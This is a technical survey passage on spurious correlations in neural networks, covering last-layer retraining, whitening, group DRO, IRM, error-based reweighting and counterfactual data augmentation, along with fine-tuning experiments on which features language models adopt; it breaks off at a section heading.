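In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to measure how well networks had learned the relevant features. They compared ERM with group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks the same way, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. On all six of their datasets, the methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy were at most one or two points ahead of ERM after retraining. The advantage of these methods before retraining therefore came mainly from a better last layer.

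Weight decay is a similar case. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. An ImageNet-trained ResNet with only a new last layer fitted reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. ConvNext Large, a bigger network with more pretraining, reached 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Its pretraining data included many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Networks that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds.

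The networks in the experiment with grey backgrounds may therefore have learned little about birds from Waterbirds, and fine-tuning may only have preserved what they had already learned in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Fine-tuning improved the representation more consistently on their other image datasets, which included satellite photographs and chest X-rays.

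The X-ray task was to detect collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the spurious feature. Retraining the last layer often didn't help. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer already weighted the features well. But retraining would also fail if the representation contained too little information about lungs without drains, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

### Whitening

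Retraining on balanced groups requires someone to label the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues propose a change to linear probes that doesn't require these labels and is based on the scale of the features. Suppose the background number in a representation is +5 or −5 and the bird number is +1 or −1. To add 1 to the score, the background needs a weight of only 0.2, while the bird needs a weight of 1. Linear classifiers usually have a penalty on the squared weights, which is 0.04 for the background and 1 for the bird. This 25-fold difference favors the background, even if it is the less reliable feature.

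In general, a contribution of size v from a direction with variance λ incurs a penalty of v²/λ, so the same contribution is penalized less when the variance is larger. Whitening removes this advantage by subtracting the mean, finding directions in which the numbers are uncorrelated, and dividing the value along each direction by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1. Rescaling each of the 2,048 numbers separately isn't enough, because a background that slightly affects hundreds of them at once still produces one direction with a very large variance.

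Holstege and colleagues analyzed a maximum-margin classifier on artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The core and spurious features are equally noisy, apart from a scale factor on the spurious one. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, their formula gives a typical contribution to the score of 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. Magnifying the spurious feature doesn't change these values. If the standard deviation is 1, the contributions are 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the advantage of scale, but a spurious feature that adds information about the training labels remains useful.

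On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Combining it with group-balanced retraining raised accuracy further on Waterbirds but did not change it significantly on the other two datasets. Before whitening, the probes mostly used the directions with the largest variance. Afterwards they used directions with much less variance, which supports the proposed explanation.

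The method assumes that the spurious feature has the larger variance, which may be false for negation words in MultiNLI. When the core feature has the larger variance, whitening removes a useful bias toward it. Whitening can also magnify directions that are almost entirely noise, especially when the representation has about as many dimensions as there are examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a more cautious estimate of the variances.

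### Cases where retraining is not enough

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the procedure to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. For the balanced and test sets, they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

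| Group | ERM | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but it isn't clear that the classifier stopped using patches. The original network did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without patches, so patches can't explain most of its errors there. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, so retraining on the balanced set would make any classifier more likely to predict "malignant". After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on images with patches than on those without in both classes, perhaps because the new last layer could distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

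Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to the lesion and some to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when both were present. Changing the weight given to such a neuron affects both features. The researchers caution that activation maps may not be accurate enough to be conclusive.

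The missing information is easier to identify in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023). Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog, and the label depended on the photograph. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. When Du combined digits and photographs freely in the test, the network's accuracy was 49.2%. Retraining the last layer on such combinations raised it to 68.1%, still far below the 87.8% of a network trained on the photographs alone.

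Yet even before retraining, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. During training, it needed the core feature to tell cars from cats, which shared a digit, but it could tell cars from trucks by the digit alone. It learned the part of the core feature that still reduced the loss and learned the rest poorly, as gradient starvation theory would predict.

A linear probe could also fail because the representation encodes the feature nonlinearly. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by using small nonlinear networks as probes. When an easy feature was more predictive than a difficult one, these probes couldn't recover the difficult feature either, and did only slightly better than linear probes.

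In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences of 50 tokens. Each sequence contained one of 100 "facts", which were pairs of tokens that belong together, like a country and its capital. The other tokens came from one of ten templates, which could differ in their statistical patterns and in where they placed the pair. In the least diverse training data, each fact appeared in only one template. Models trained on this data completed familiar combinations of fact and template correctly but often failed when a known fact appeared in a new template.

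The researchers then retrained only the last layer of such a model on data in which each fact appeared in nine templates, and performance barely improved. They also took a model trained on the diverse data and retrained its last layer on the least diverse data. This worked perfectly, but performance dropped when they let the other layers change too. The low-diversity data had therefore produced a bad representation, and could even damage a good one.

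Behnia and colleagues trained a new model on low-diversity data but gave it the frozen input embeddings of a good model. The new model handled positions and statistical patterns almost perfectly, but it also needed the good model's last layer to recall facts in new templates.

### What would explain both results

These failures fit the limits that Kirichenko and colleagues stated. They concluded that a probe can recover the core feature if the correlation is below 100%, or if the core feature isn't too much more complex than the spurious one. Pretraining seems to be just as important.

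| Task | Pretrained | Counterexamples in training | Can a new last layer use the core feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | 5% | yes |
| Waterbirds | yes | none | yes |
| Waterbirds | no | 5% | much less well |
| Digit above a car or truck | no | 1% or 5% | yes |
| Digit above clothing or another digit | no | none | yes |
| Digit above a car or truck | no | none | not with high accuracy |
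| Facts, each in one template | no | none | hardly at all |

A pretrained network may already have the core feature, in which case fine-tuning only has to preserve it. A network trained from scratch has to learn the feature from the task, and will do so only if the feature helps reduce the loss. Counterexamples make the core feature more useful for reducing the loss, although 4,795 Waterbirds images are probably too few for a network to learn much about birds. Without counterexamples, the network may still learn an easy core feature, such as the shape of a coat, but not a difficult one.

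Noise may also affect how well a network learns core features. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) found that ERM learns them well only when their relation to the label is less noisy than that of the spurious features. The original Colored MNIST doesn't meet this condition, since colour predicts its training labels better than shape does.

The *Facts in Stats* models had neither pretraining nor counterexamples, so their failure doesn't show which of the two was needed. To test directly whether pretraining is enough, one could fine-tune a pretrained language model on new facts that each appear in a single template, then retrain only its last layer on varied templates. If it is, the model should recall those facts in templates where it has never seen them.

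## Training methods that reduce reliance, and the information each one needs

ERM's average loss doesn't indicate which feature matters, so a method that reduces reliance on a spurious feature needs that information from another source. The most demanding methods require a label for the spurious feature in every training example. Others need only a record of where each example came from, and some try to infer the minority groups from a network's behaviour early in training. A developer who can locate the feature in the input can also edit it to create the missing counterexamples.

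### Group labels for every training example

If a developer knows the background of every Waterbirds image, the simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by

weight = N / (m × n)

where N is the number of training examples, m the number of groups and n the size of the example's own group. The weights are 0.34 for a landbird on land, 1.1 for a waterbird on water, 6.5 for a landbird on water and 21.4 for a waterbird on land. A waterbird on land therefore counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. All four groups have the same total influence, and a rule that uses only the background gets half of the weighted data wrong.

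Reweighting does little for a network large enough to memorise the counterexamples, because its loss on them is almost zero and stays almost zero when multiplied by 62. Discarding data until the groups are equal avoids this problem, but leaves only 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. A network that follows the background then has to memorise half of its training set instead of 5%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that discarding majority examples gave low minority error in overparameterised models where reweighting had failed.

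Equal weights may also be wrong if one group is harder than the others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues define its objective as

minimise, over the model's parameters, the largest of the groups' average losses

Like worst-group accuracy, this gives a bound for every possible mixture of the groups. Their algorithm gives each group a weight q, equal at the start, and repeats three steps:

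1. Compute the loss on a few examples and multiply the q of each group by e^(η × its loss), where η is a small step size.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Suppose η is 0.1, one of four groups has a loss of 2, and the other three each have a loss of 0.1. The hard group's weight rises from 25% to 29% after one update, and would reach 94% after 20 updates if the losses stayed the same. In practice, that group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights shift again.

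With standard settings, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as ERM:

| Benchmark | Standard settings | Strong penalty | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it already minimizes both average and worst-group training loss. Group DRO therefore needs a strong penalty or early stopping to keep the training losses from falling to near zero. Even then, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is tuned. For Waterbirds, this adds about eight times as much to the smallest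 group's loss as to the largest group's.

Group DRO optimises only for the groups it is given. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) that there is always some group whose omission either makes group DRO no better than ERM on its own objective or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group. In their experiments on CivilComments, group DRO still beat ERM when they revealed only one identity at a time, such as "Muslim". Worst-group accuracy over all identities was 63% to 67% with group DRO and 48.0% with ERM. But retraining the classifier with toxic and non-toxic comments balanced, which requires no group labels in training, gave 62% to 63%, so much of the gain may have come from balancing the two labels.

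### Several training environments

Hospitals and photographers often record the source of an image even when nobody has labelled its background. In Colored MNIST, the developer knows only that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

Group DRO can't use this information well. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst environment's error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. In any mixture of these two environments, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so the colour rule always has the lower error. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) confirms that group DRO fails on the reversed test in this set-up. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), Jo, Kim and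 colleagues report that group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% when the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the difference between the environments. It looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same last layer is the best possible in every environment. Solving this exactly is difficult because each environment adds a requirement that is itself an optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises the sum over environments of

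loss + λ × (slope of the loss when all outputs are multiplied by w, at w = 1)²

If the slope is zero, making all the outputs slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best score for a prediction from colour alone is log 4, or 1.39, in the 80% environment and log 9, or 2.20, in the 90% environment. A network that uses 1.73 for both is overconfident in the 80% environment, where the slope is +0.087, and underconfident in the 90% environment, where it is −0.087. For shape the best score is 1.10 in both environments, so the slopes are zero. The colour rule still has the lower average loss (0.42 compared with 0.56), and λ must exceed about 19 for the shape rule to have the lower loss once the penalty is included. Experimenters use much larger values. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*,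 λ is 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then between 100 and a million.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM scored 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the reversed test, where ERM had scored 17.1%.

One criticism is that the penalty tests for too little. A predictor can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others in such a way that the errors cancel and the slope is zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates this on its two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where shape is right 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. Consider a predictor that follows the shape with an output of 0.96 when colour agrees and 0.29 when it conflicts. Its penalty is zero in every environment, and its mean squared error in training is 0.30 and 0.33, below the 0.36 of the predictor that ignores colour. IRMv1 therefore prefers it. If colour then agrees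 only 10% of the time, its error rises to 0.76, which is worse than ERM's 0.61. (As with ERM, accuracy stays at 90%.)

A strong penalty can also push a network towards using no feature at all, since a constant prediction is invariant too. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports the loss of IRMv1 on Colored MNIST under two optimisation procedures. One gave a loss of 0.69 in both training and test, the same as a network that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The other gave 0.62 in training and 0.69 in test. The test loss was 0.58 for a network without access to the spurious feature and 1.44 for ERM. IRMv1 avoided ERM's confident mistakes in these runs, but it is doubtful that it learned much about shape.

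Choosing λ is also difficult. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings using held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored about 10% on the reversed environment, as did ERM. The colour rule is more accurate on such held-out data, so ordinary validation selects settings under which IRM fails.

### Inferring the groups from early training

Many methods try to find the minority groups without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network by ERM for a while, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples are repeated many times. JTT relies on networks learning the spurious feature first. If the first network uses the background to classify images, its errors are mostly images that break the correlation between background and label.

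Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a mathematical account for wide networks with one hidden layer. In the first steps such a network behaves almost like a linear one. Up to a common factor, the contributions to the output for a cow are

core feature: (strength of the core feature)² × share of cows in the data

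spurious feature: (strength of the spurious feature)² × (share of cows with this background − share of camels with it)

For the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the share of cows is 0.5 and the difference in the last bracket is 0.45 for grass and −0.45 for sand. If both features have a strength of 1, a cow on grass gets an output of 0.95 and a cow on sand 0.05. If the background is twice as strong, the outputs are 2.3 and −1.3.

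Going by these numbers, errors seem to be an incomplete signal. With equal strengths, the network still classifies the cow on sand correctly, so JTT would miss it, even though the network's output for it is far from its output for a cow on grass. SPARE, a method from Yang and colleagues, instead clusters the outputs within each class after one or two passes through the data, then samples examples from small clusters more often. In their experiments, JTT put many more minority examples in the majority group than SPARE did. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6% for SPARE and 83.1% for JTT. On CelebA, it was 90.3% for SPARE and 81.5% for JTT.

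The difference was larger on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a fire hydrant, are spurious features. When JTT used errors from the first pass, accuracy dropped by 8 points on images with an unusual background and 13 points on images with an unusual object. With errors from the second pass, the drops were 23 and 5 points, so reducing reliance on the object increased reliance on the background. With SPARE, the drops were 5 and 3 points.

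Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to ImageNet photographs without a spurious feature in mind. They used the clusters to find a correlation between green leaves and insects, which made the network mistake frogs for insects. Accuracy on the minority group of frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. These percentages match 21 and 24 correct answers out of 26, so the improvement may amount to three photographs, which makes the size of the gain less convincing than the discovery of the correlation.

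Wrong labels are a serious problem for methods that select examples by their errors or high losses. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong and the first network follows the background exactly. Its predictions would disagree with the labels of 216 correctly labelled counterexamples and about 456 mislabelled majority images. The mislabelled majority images would then make up about two thirds of the examples that JTT repeats.

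Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping 30% of the labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% for group DRO, and from 88.3% to 52.9% for a method that retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. Group DRO had correct group labels in this experiment but still shifted weight towards high losses. Jo and colleagues' own method had 85.3% worst-group accuracy with the flipped labels. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble known counterexamples with the same label in a pretrained network's representation. These counterexamples come from a validation set with correct labels and group labels, so the method uses additional information in place of the unreliable losses.

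### Rank-constrained adaptation

Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, also starts from a network's errors but makes a much smaller correction. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and then freezes it. For each remaining example, it computes the probability p that the network assigns to the right label, and gives the example a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), so that examples the network handles badly count more. It then finds the k directions in which the representations of the weighted examples vary most. The new class scores are

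new scores = old scores + a linear function of the representation's position along these k directions

With 2,048 numbers in the representation and two classes, refitting the whole last layer means choosing 4,096 weights, whereas MARLA requires choosing only 2k. This restriction seems to prevent harmful changes elsewhere. Worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with the restriction and 82.0% without it on Waterbirds, and 75.3% and 56.4% on a set of chest X-rays. Like last-layer retraining, MARLA can't recover a core feature that the representation lacks. Wrong labels can also lead to a poor choice of directions, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge.

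### Group labels used only for tuning

A method that trains without group labels may still need them for tuning. Anyone using a method like Just Train Twice (JTT) has to choose when to collect the first model's errors and how many times to repeat those examples when training the second model. They usually pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels.

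JTT's published worst-group accuracies, tuned with validation group labels, are 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 69.3% on CivilComments. Gourabathina and colleagues reran it, tuning only on the lowest accuracy of any class, and got 71.2%, 48.3% and 51.0%. That was worse than ordinary training (ERM) on CelebA and CivilComments, where ERM scored 57.6% and 63.2% in the same comparison. MARLA lost only 0.6 to 2.2 points on the three datasets. SPARE needs less tuning than JTT because the theory narrows the search to the first few passes, but Yang and colleagues still used validation groups to choose the pass on the standard benchmarks.

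### Edited and generated counterexamples

All the reweighting methods assume that the training data contain some counterexamples. Roder and Schweighofer tested this assumption by training on Waterbirds both with and without the two minority groups:

| Method | Worst group, minority groups included | Worst group, minority groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
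| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Last layer retrained with more weight on high losses | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Images edited using exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Reweighting can't increase the influence of a group that has no training examples. With only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, group DRO can compare only those two groups, and the background rule is right for both. Balancing them makes the two kinds of bird equally common but doesn't favor using the bird over the background. It isn't clear why the reweighting methods do even worse than ERM here.

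The same study used images of four dog breeds. In three tasks, a tenth of the training images showed a background shared by all the breeds, which partly broke the correlation between breed and background. On these tasks, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 3 to 20 points higher than ERM's. In three other tasks, the correlation remained largely intact, and group DRO was 3 to 4 points worse than ERM.

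Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping needs labels that show where the bird is. They divided 287 training images into a grid and labelled each patch as bird or background. They trained a small network on these labels to separate the birds from the backgrounds in all the other images, and used a second network to fill the holes that the birds left. They then pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trained an ordinary classifier on the results by ERM. The method needs no background labels because it chooses the backgrounds at random.

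The patch labels specify that the task is about birds, which ambiguous data leave open. The method still worked when the patches included too much background, but did much worse when they covered too little of the bird, perhaps because parts of birds then remained in the backgrounds. Filling the holes with the image's average colour lowered performance by only about two points. The method works only for spurious features that a developer can cut out of the picture, so it couldn't separate gender from a photograph of a face.

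*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tries to generate counterexamples without knowing the spurious feature. The method groups the images of each class by their CLIP representations, fine-tunes an image generator on the groups, and produces more images of the rare ones. On Waterbirds, adding generic generated pictures of the birds reduced worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5%, while adding pictures of the rare groups raised it to 77.5%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set of generated images then raised it to 89.5%. The method assumes that the spurious feature is conspicuous enough to shape the groups, as backgrounds and gender apparently are. Some rare groups may reflect only an unusual pose or lighting.

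In text, a developer can change either the spurious feature or the core feature. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) changes the spurious one. Its example is a classifier that diagnoses patients from clinical notes and may rely on the writing style of the caregiver who treats a particular condition. A language model rewrites each note in the style of every other caregiver, and the diagnosis stays the same. With N notes and K caregivers, the classifier trains on N × K notes in which style and diagnosis are unrelated.

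Feder and colleagues argue that accurately rewriting notes needs less data than reweighting, which relies on the few real notes with rare combinations of caregiver and diagnosis. But inaccurate rewriting can introduce new errors. For example, if one caregiver always records blood pressure, a model imitating that caregiver may invent a reading. Feder and colleagues therefore give the language model example notes about similar patients, matched using other information in the records.

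*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) keeps the spurious feature and changes the label. In SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" contradict their premises. To create counterexamples, a language model made small changes to the premise so that the unchanged hypothesis received a different label. The same model and a second one then checked each result, and both had to approve it. Each suspicious phrase then appeared equally often with two conflicting labels.

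Consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both the original and the edited example right, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Training only on the pairs reduced accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%, but mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly drawn for each pass, kept it at 88.4% without reducing consistency. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and contained similar phrases, so the result gives little evidence about cues that the search for phrases missed.

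### Comparisons with carefully tuned ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared ERM with specialised methods on seven datasets, using the same networks and tuning effort for each. Carefully tuned ERM performed as well on average as the best specialised methods, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that many reported improvements came from weak baselines. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They tested the methods on data from new environments, and the methods had environment labels but no labels for the spurious feature.

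Results from 2026 support them on some datasets. Gourabathina and colleagues compared methods without group labels. On hospital records of heart patients, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Most of the specialised methods did worse, some by more than 40 points. MARLA reached 94.2%, but its lead over ERM was within the variation between runs. On MultiNLI, using validation groups to tune ERM raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 69.5%, about the same as MARLA's 69.6%, though two other methods reached about 73%. On the chest X-rays, ERM scored 41.7%, but retraining the classifier with balanced diagnoses raised this to 74.6%, close to the best result from any method for spurious correlations.

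On Waterbirds and CelebA the specialised methods have a clear advantage. The table shows worst-group accuracies from 2026 papers:

| Method | Information beyond the class labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, as reported by Jo and colleagues | none | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| ERM, as reported by Gourabathina and colleagues | none | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Generated images (Luo and colleagues) | none | 89.5% | 85.7% | – |
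| MARLA | none | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| MARLA | validation groups | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| Weighting by resemblance to known counterexamples (Jo and colleagues) | validation groups | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Group DRO, as reported by Jo and colleagues | training and validation groups | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| Background swapping (Roder and Schweighofer) | bird patches marked in 287 images | about 93% | – | – |

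Differences of one or two points between papers mean little, since their ERM baselines differ by more than that. The gains of 15 to 40 points over ERM on the two image datasets are too large for baseline differences to explain. But researchers have developed methods on these datasets for years, and both contain a conspicuous spurious feature and some examples that run counter to the spurious correlation. The hospital records are probably a better guide to what a developer can expect when nobody knows which feature is spurious, or whether there is one.

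## How the mix of fine-tuning examples decides which feature is adopted

Developers who fine-tune a language model often write or collect the examples themselves, so they can decide how many counterexamples to include. If they include none, the data fit either feature, and the model adopts the one it picks up more readily. The number of counterexamples needed to change this depends on both features and on the model's pretraining.

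### Spanish code and English prose

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. Every X passage was in Spanish and contained code, and every Y passage was in English and contained none. The prompt didn't explain the categories. When the researchers tested the model on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code, it sorted them by language.

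They then did the same with other features, 37 in all, each with two values. Some features concerned style (formal or casual, emotional or neutral) and some concerned content (accurate or false, harmful or harmless advice). Others were marks that a program added, such as the word "walnut". The researchers could build passages for 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and they trained on each pair in both directions, so that Spanish went with code in one run and with prose in another. One language model wrote most of the passages and a second checked that they had the intended features. Both categories covered the same topics, so the topic couldn't be used to predict the label.

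To measure which of two features, A and B, the model followed, the researchers took the log-odds of the answer indicated by A against the answer indicated by B. They averaged these over the two combinations that were absent from training. The result, D(A, B), is positive if the model follows A and negative if it follows B. They then looked for a single number for each feature, its strength S, such that

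D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B)

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the model favours, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language had a strength of 12 and code a strength of 5 (invented numbers), the difference of 7 would mean the model should favour language with a probability of 99.9%.

The results were mostly consistent with giving each feature a single strength. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time. The results would have been circular if, for example, code had beaten formality and formality had beaten language, because language beat code. The researchers also left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted which feature the model would follow on the missing pair. They were right for 92.4% of the pairs.

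The strongest features included language and leetspeak (writing "3" for "e" or "0" for "o"), both of which affect the whole passage. False claims, harmful advice, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. In one run, the training data paired an emotional tone with false claims and a neutral tone with accurate ones. The researchers then gave the model a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The model put it in the same category as the neutral, accurate passages with log-odds of 5.6, or a probability of 99.6%. A developer who used such data to train a lie detector would have got a model that classified passages by their emotional tone.

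The ranking was similar in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 on a sample of 100 pairs. In a model with 27 billion parameters, harmful advice became a considerably stronger feature, and the other safety-related features became somewhat stronger.

### Why strengths might subtract

For a linear probe on the model's internal activations, there is a simple explanation of why a difference in strengths predicts the result. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline plus or minus a vector u (plus for code, minus for prose) and plus or minus a vector v (plus for Spanish, minus for English). The two training categories are then centred on baseline + u + v and baseline − u − v. A strongly regularised probe points roughly along the difference between these centres, which is the direction u + v. Relative to the baseline, English code lies at u − v, so its score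 is

(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

The probe follows whichever feature, code or language, changes the activations more. A feature's strength is therefore the squared length of its vector. The measured strengths of the probes fitted this account well.

The fine-tuning results fitted it less well. The rank correlation between the features' strengths in probing and in fine-tuning was only 0.63. Planted marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their small effect on the average activation would suggest. The researchers couldn't establish why. One possible reason is that a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to a single word, whereas averaging over a passage dilutes that word's effect. A probe on the average activation therefore doesn't reliably predict which feature a model will adopt in fine-tuning.

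### When strength is not enough

A single measure of strength for each feature can't explain every result. The model learned mood when confident passages were cheerful and hedged ones gloomy, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. If only the strengths of the two features mattered, the direction of the pairing would make no difference. The researchers found several such cases, mostly among features with correlated activations, but no rule that predicts them.

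Results were unstable when the two features had nearly equal strengths. In about 40% of these runs, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage, so it used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature it learned.

A written instruction can supply information that ambiguous data lack. When the prompt named the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else, fine-tuning usually shifted towards that feature. The probe's results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the passage's activations. Making the weaker feature more obvious, for example by making every sentence false, shifted fine-tuning towards it by about 3.7 in log-odds on average. This reversed 58% of the near ties but not the clear results, where the gap was 10 to 30.

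These experiments are exploratory. The researchers used AI tools for much of the coding and didn't review the code in detail. They estimated about an 80% chance that the overall picture was right, but thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a fine-tuned model adopts the core feature depends on how extractable that feature is after pretraining, compared with the spurious one, and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contains against the spurious feature. Extractability is similar to availability in networks trained from scratch, but it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

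They measure extractability by a description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a feature (present or absent) in blocks. Before each block, both sides train a classifier on the blocks already sent, and the sender then pays a price for every label in the next block:

price in bits = −log₂ (probability that the classifier gives to the right label)

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 50%, 0.014 bits if it gives it 99%, and 6.6 bits if it gives it only 1%. The description length is the total number of bits for all the labels. A feature the classifier learns from a few examples has a short description length and is highly extractable. Relative extractability is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the core feature, so a high value means the core feature is comparatively easy to extract.

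Evidence is the share of the training data made up of counterexamples, which here are negative examples that have the spurious feature but not the core one. Lovering and colleagues tested shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Their first experiments used a small network without pretraining and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They tried four core features:

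| Core feature | Description length of core feature (thousand bits) | Description length of spurious feature (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 is present | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 | 0.42 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.37 |

(Guessing every label would cost only 200 thousand bits. The two highest values exceed this because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and were confidently wrong.)

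For the first core feature, a counterexample share of 0.1%, or 200 sequences, reduced the error to zero. For the last one, the network still made errors on new counterexamples even when counterexamples made up a large part of its training data.

In the second set of experiments, pretrained language models had to classify 2,000 artificial English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one task, the core feature was a word like "ever" in a place where grammar allows it, and the spurious feature was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the negation and is ungrammatical, so it is a counterexample.

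For each of 20 such pairs of features, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest tested share of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly. This share tended to fall as the relative extractability of the core feature rose, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For BERT and RoBERTa, the description length of the spurious feature alone correlated almost as strongly with the share (−0.71 and −0.73), so much of the variation came from how easy the spurious feature was to extract. When the core feature was the easier of the two, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

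Lovering and colleagues point out that their study doesn't show that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. A direct test would make a feature more extractable before fine-tuning, for instance by first training the model to parse sentences, and then check whether the model needs fewer counterexamples to adopt it.

### How many counterexamples an easy and a hard feature need

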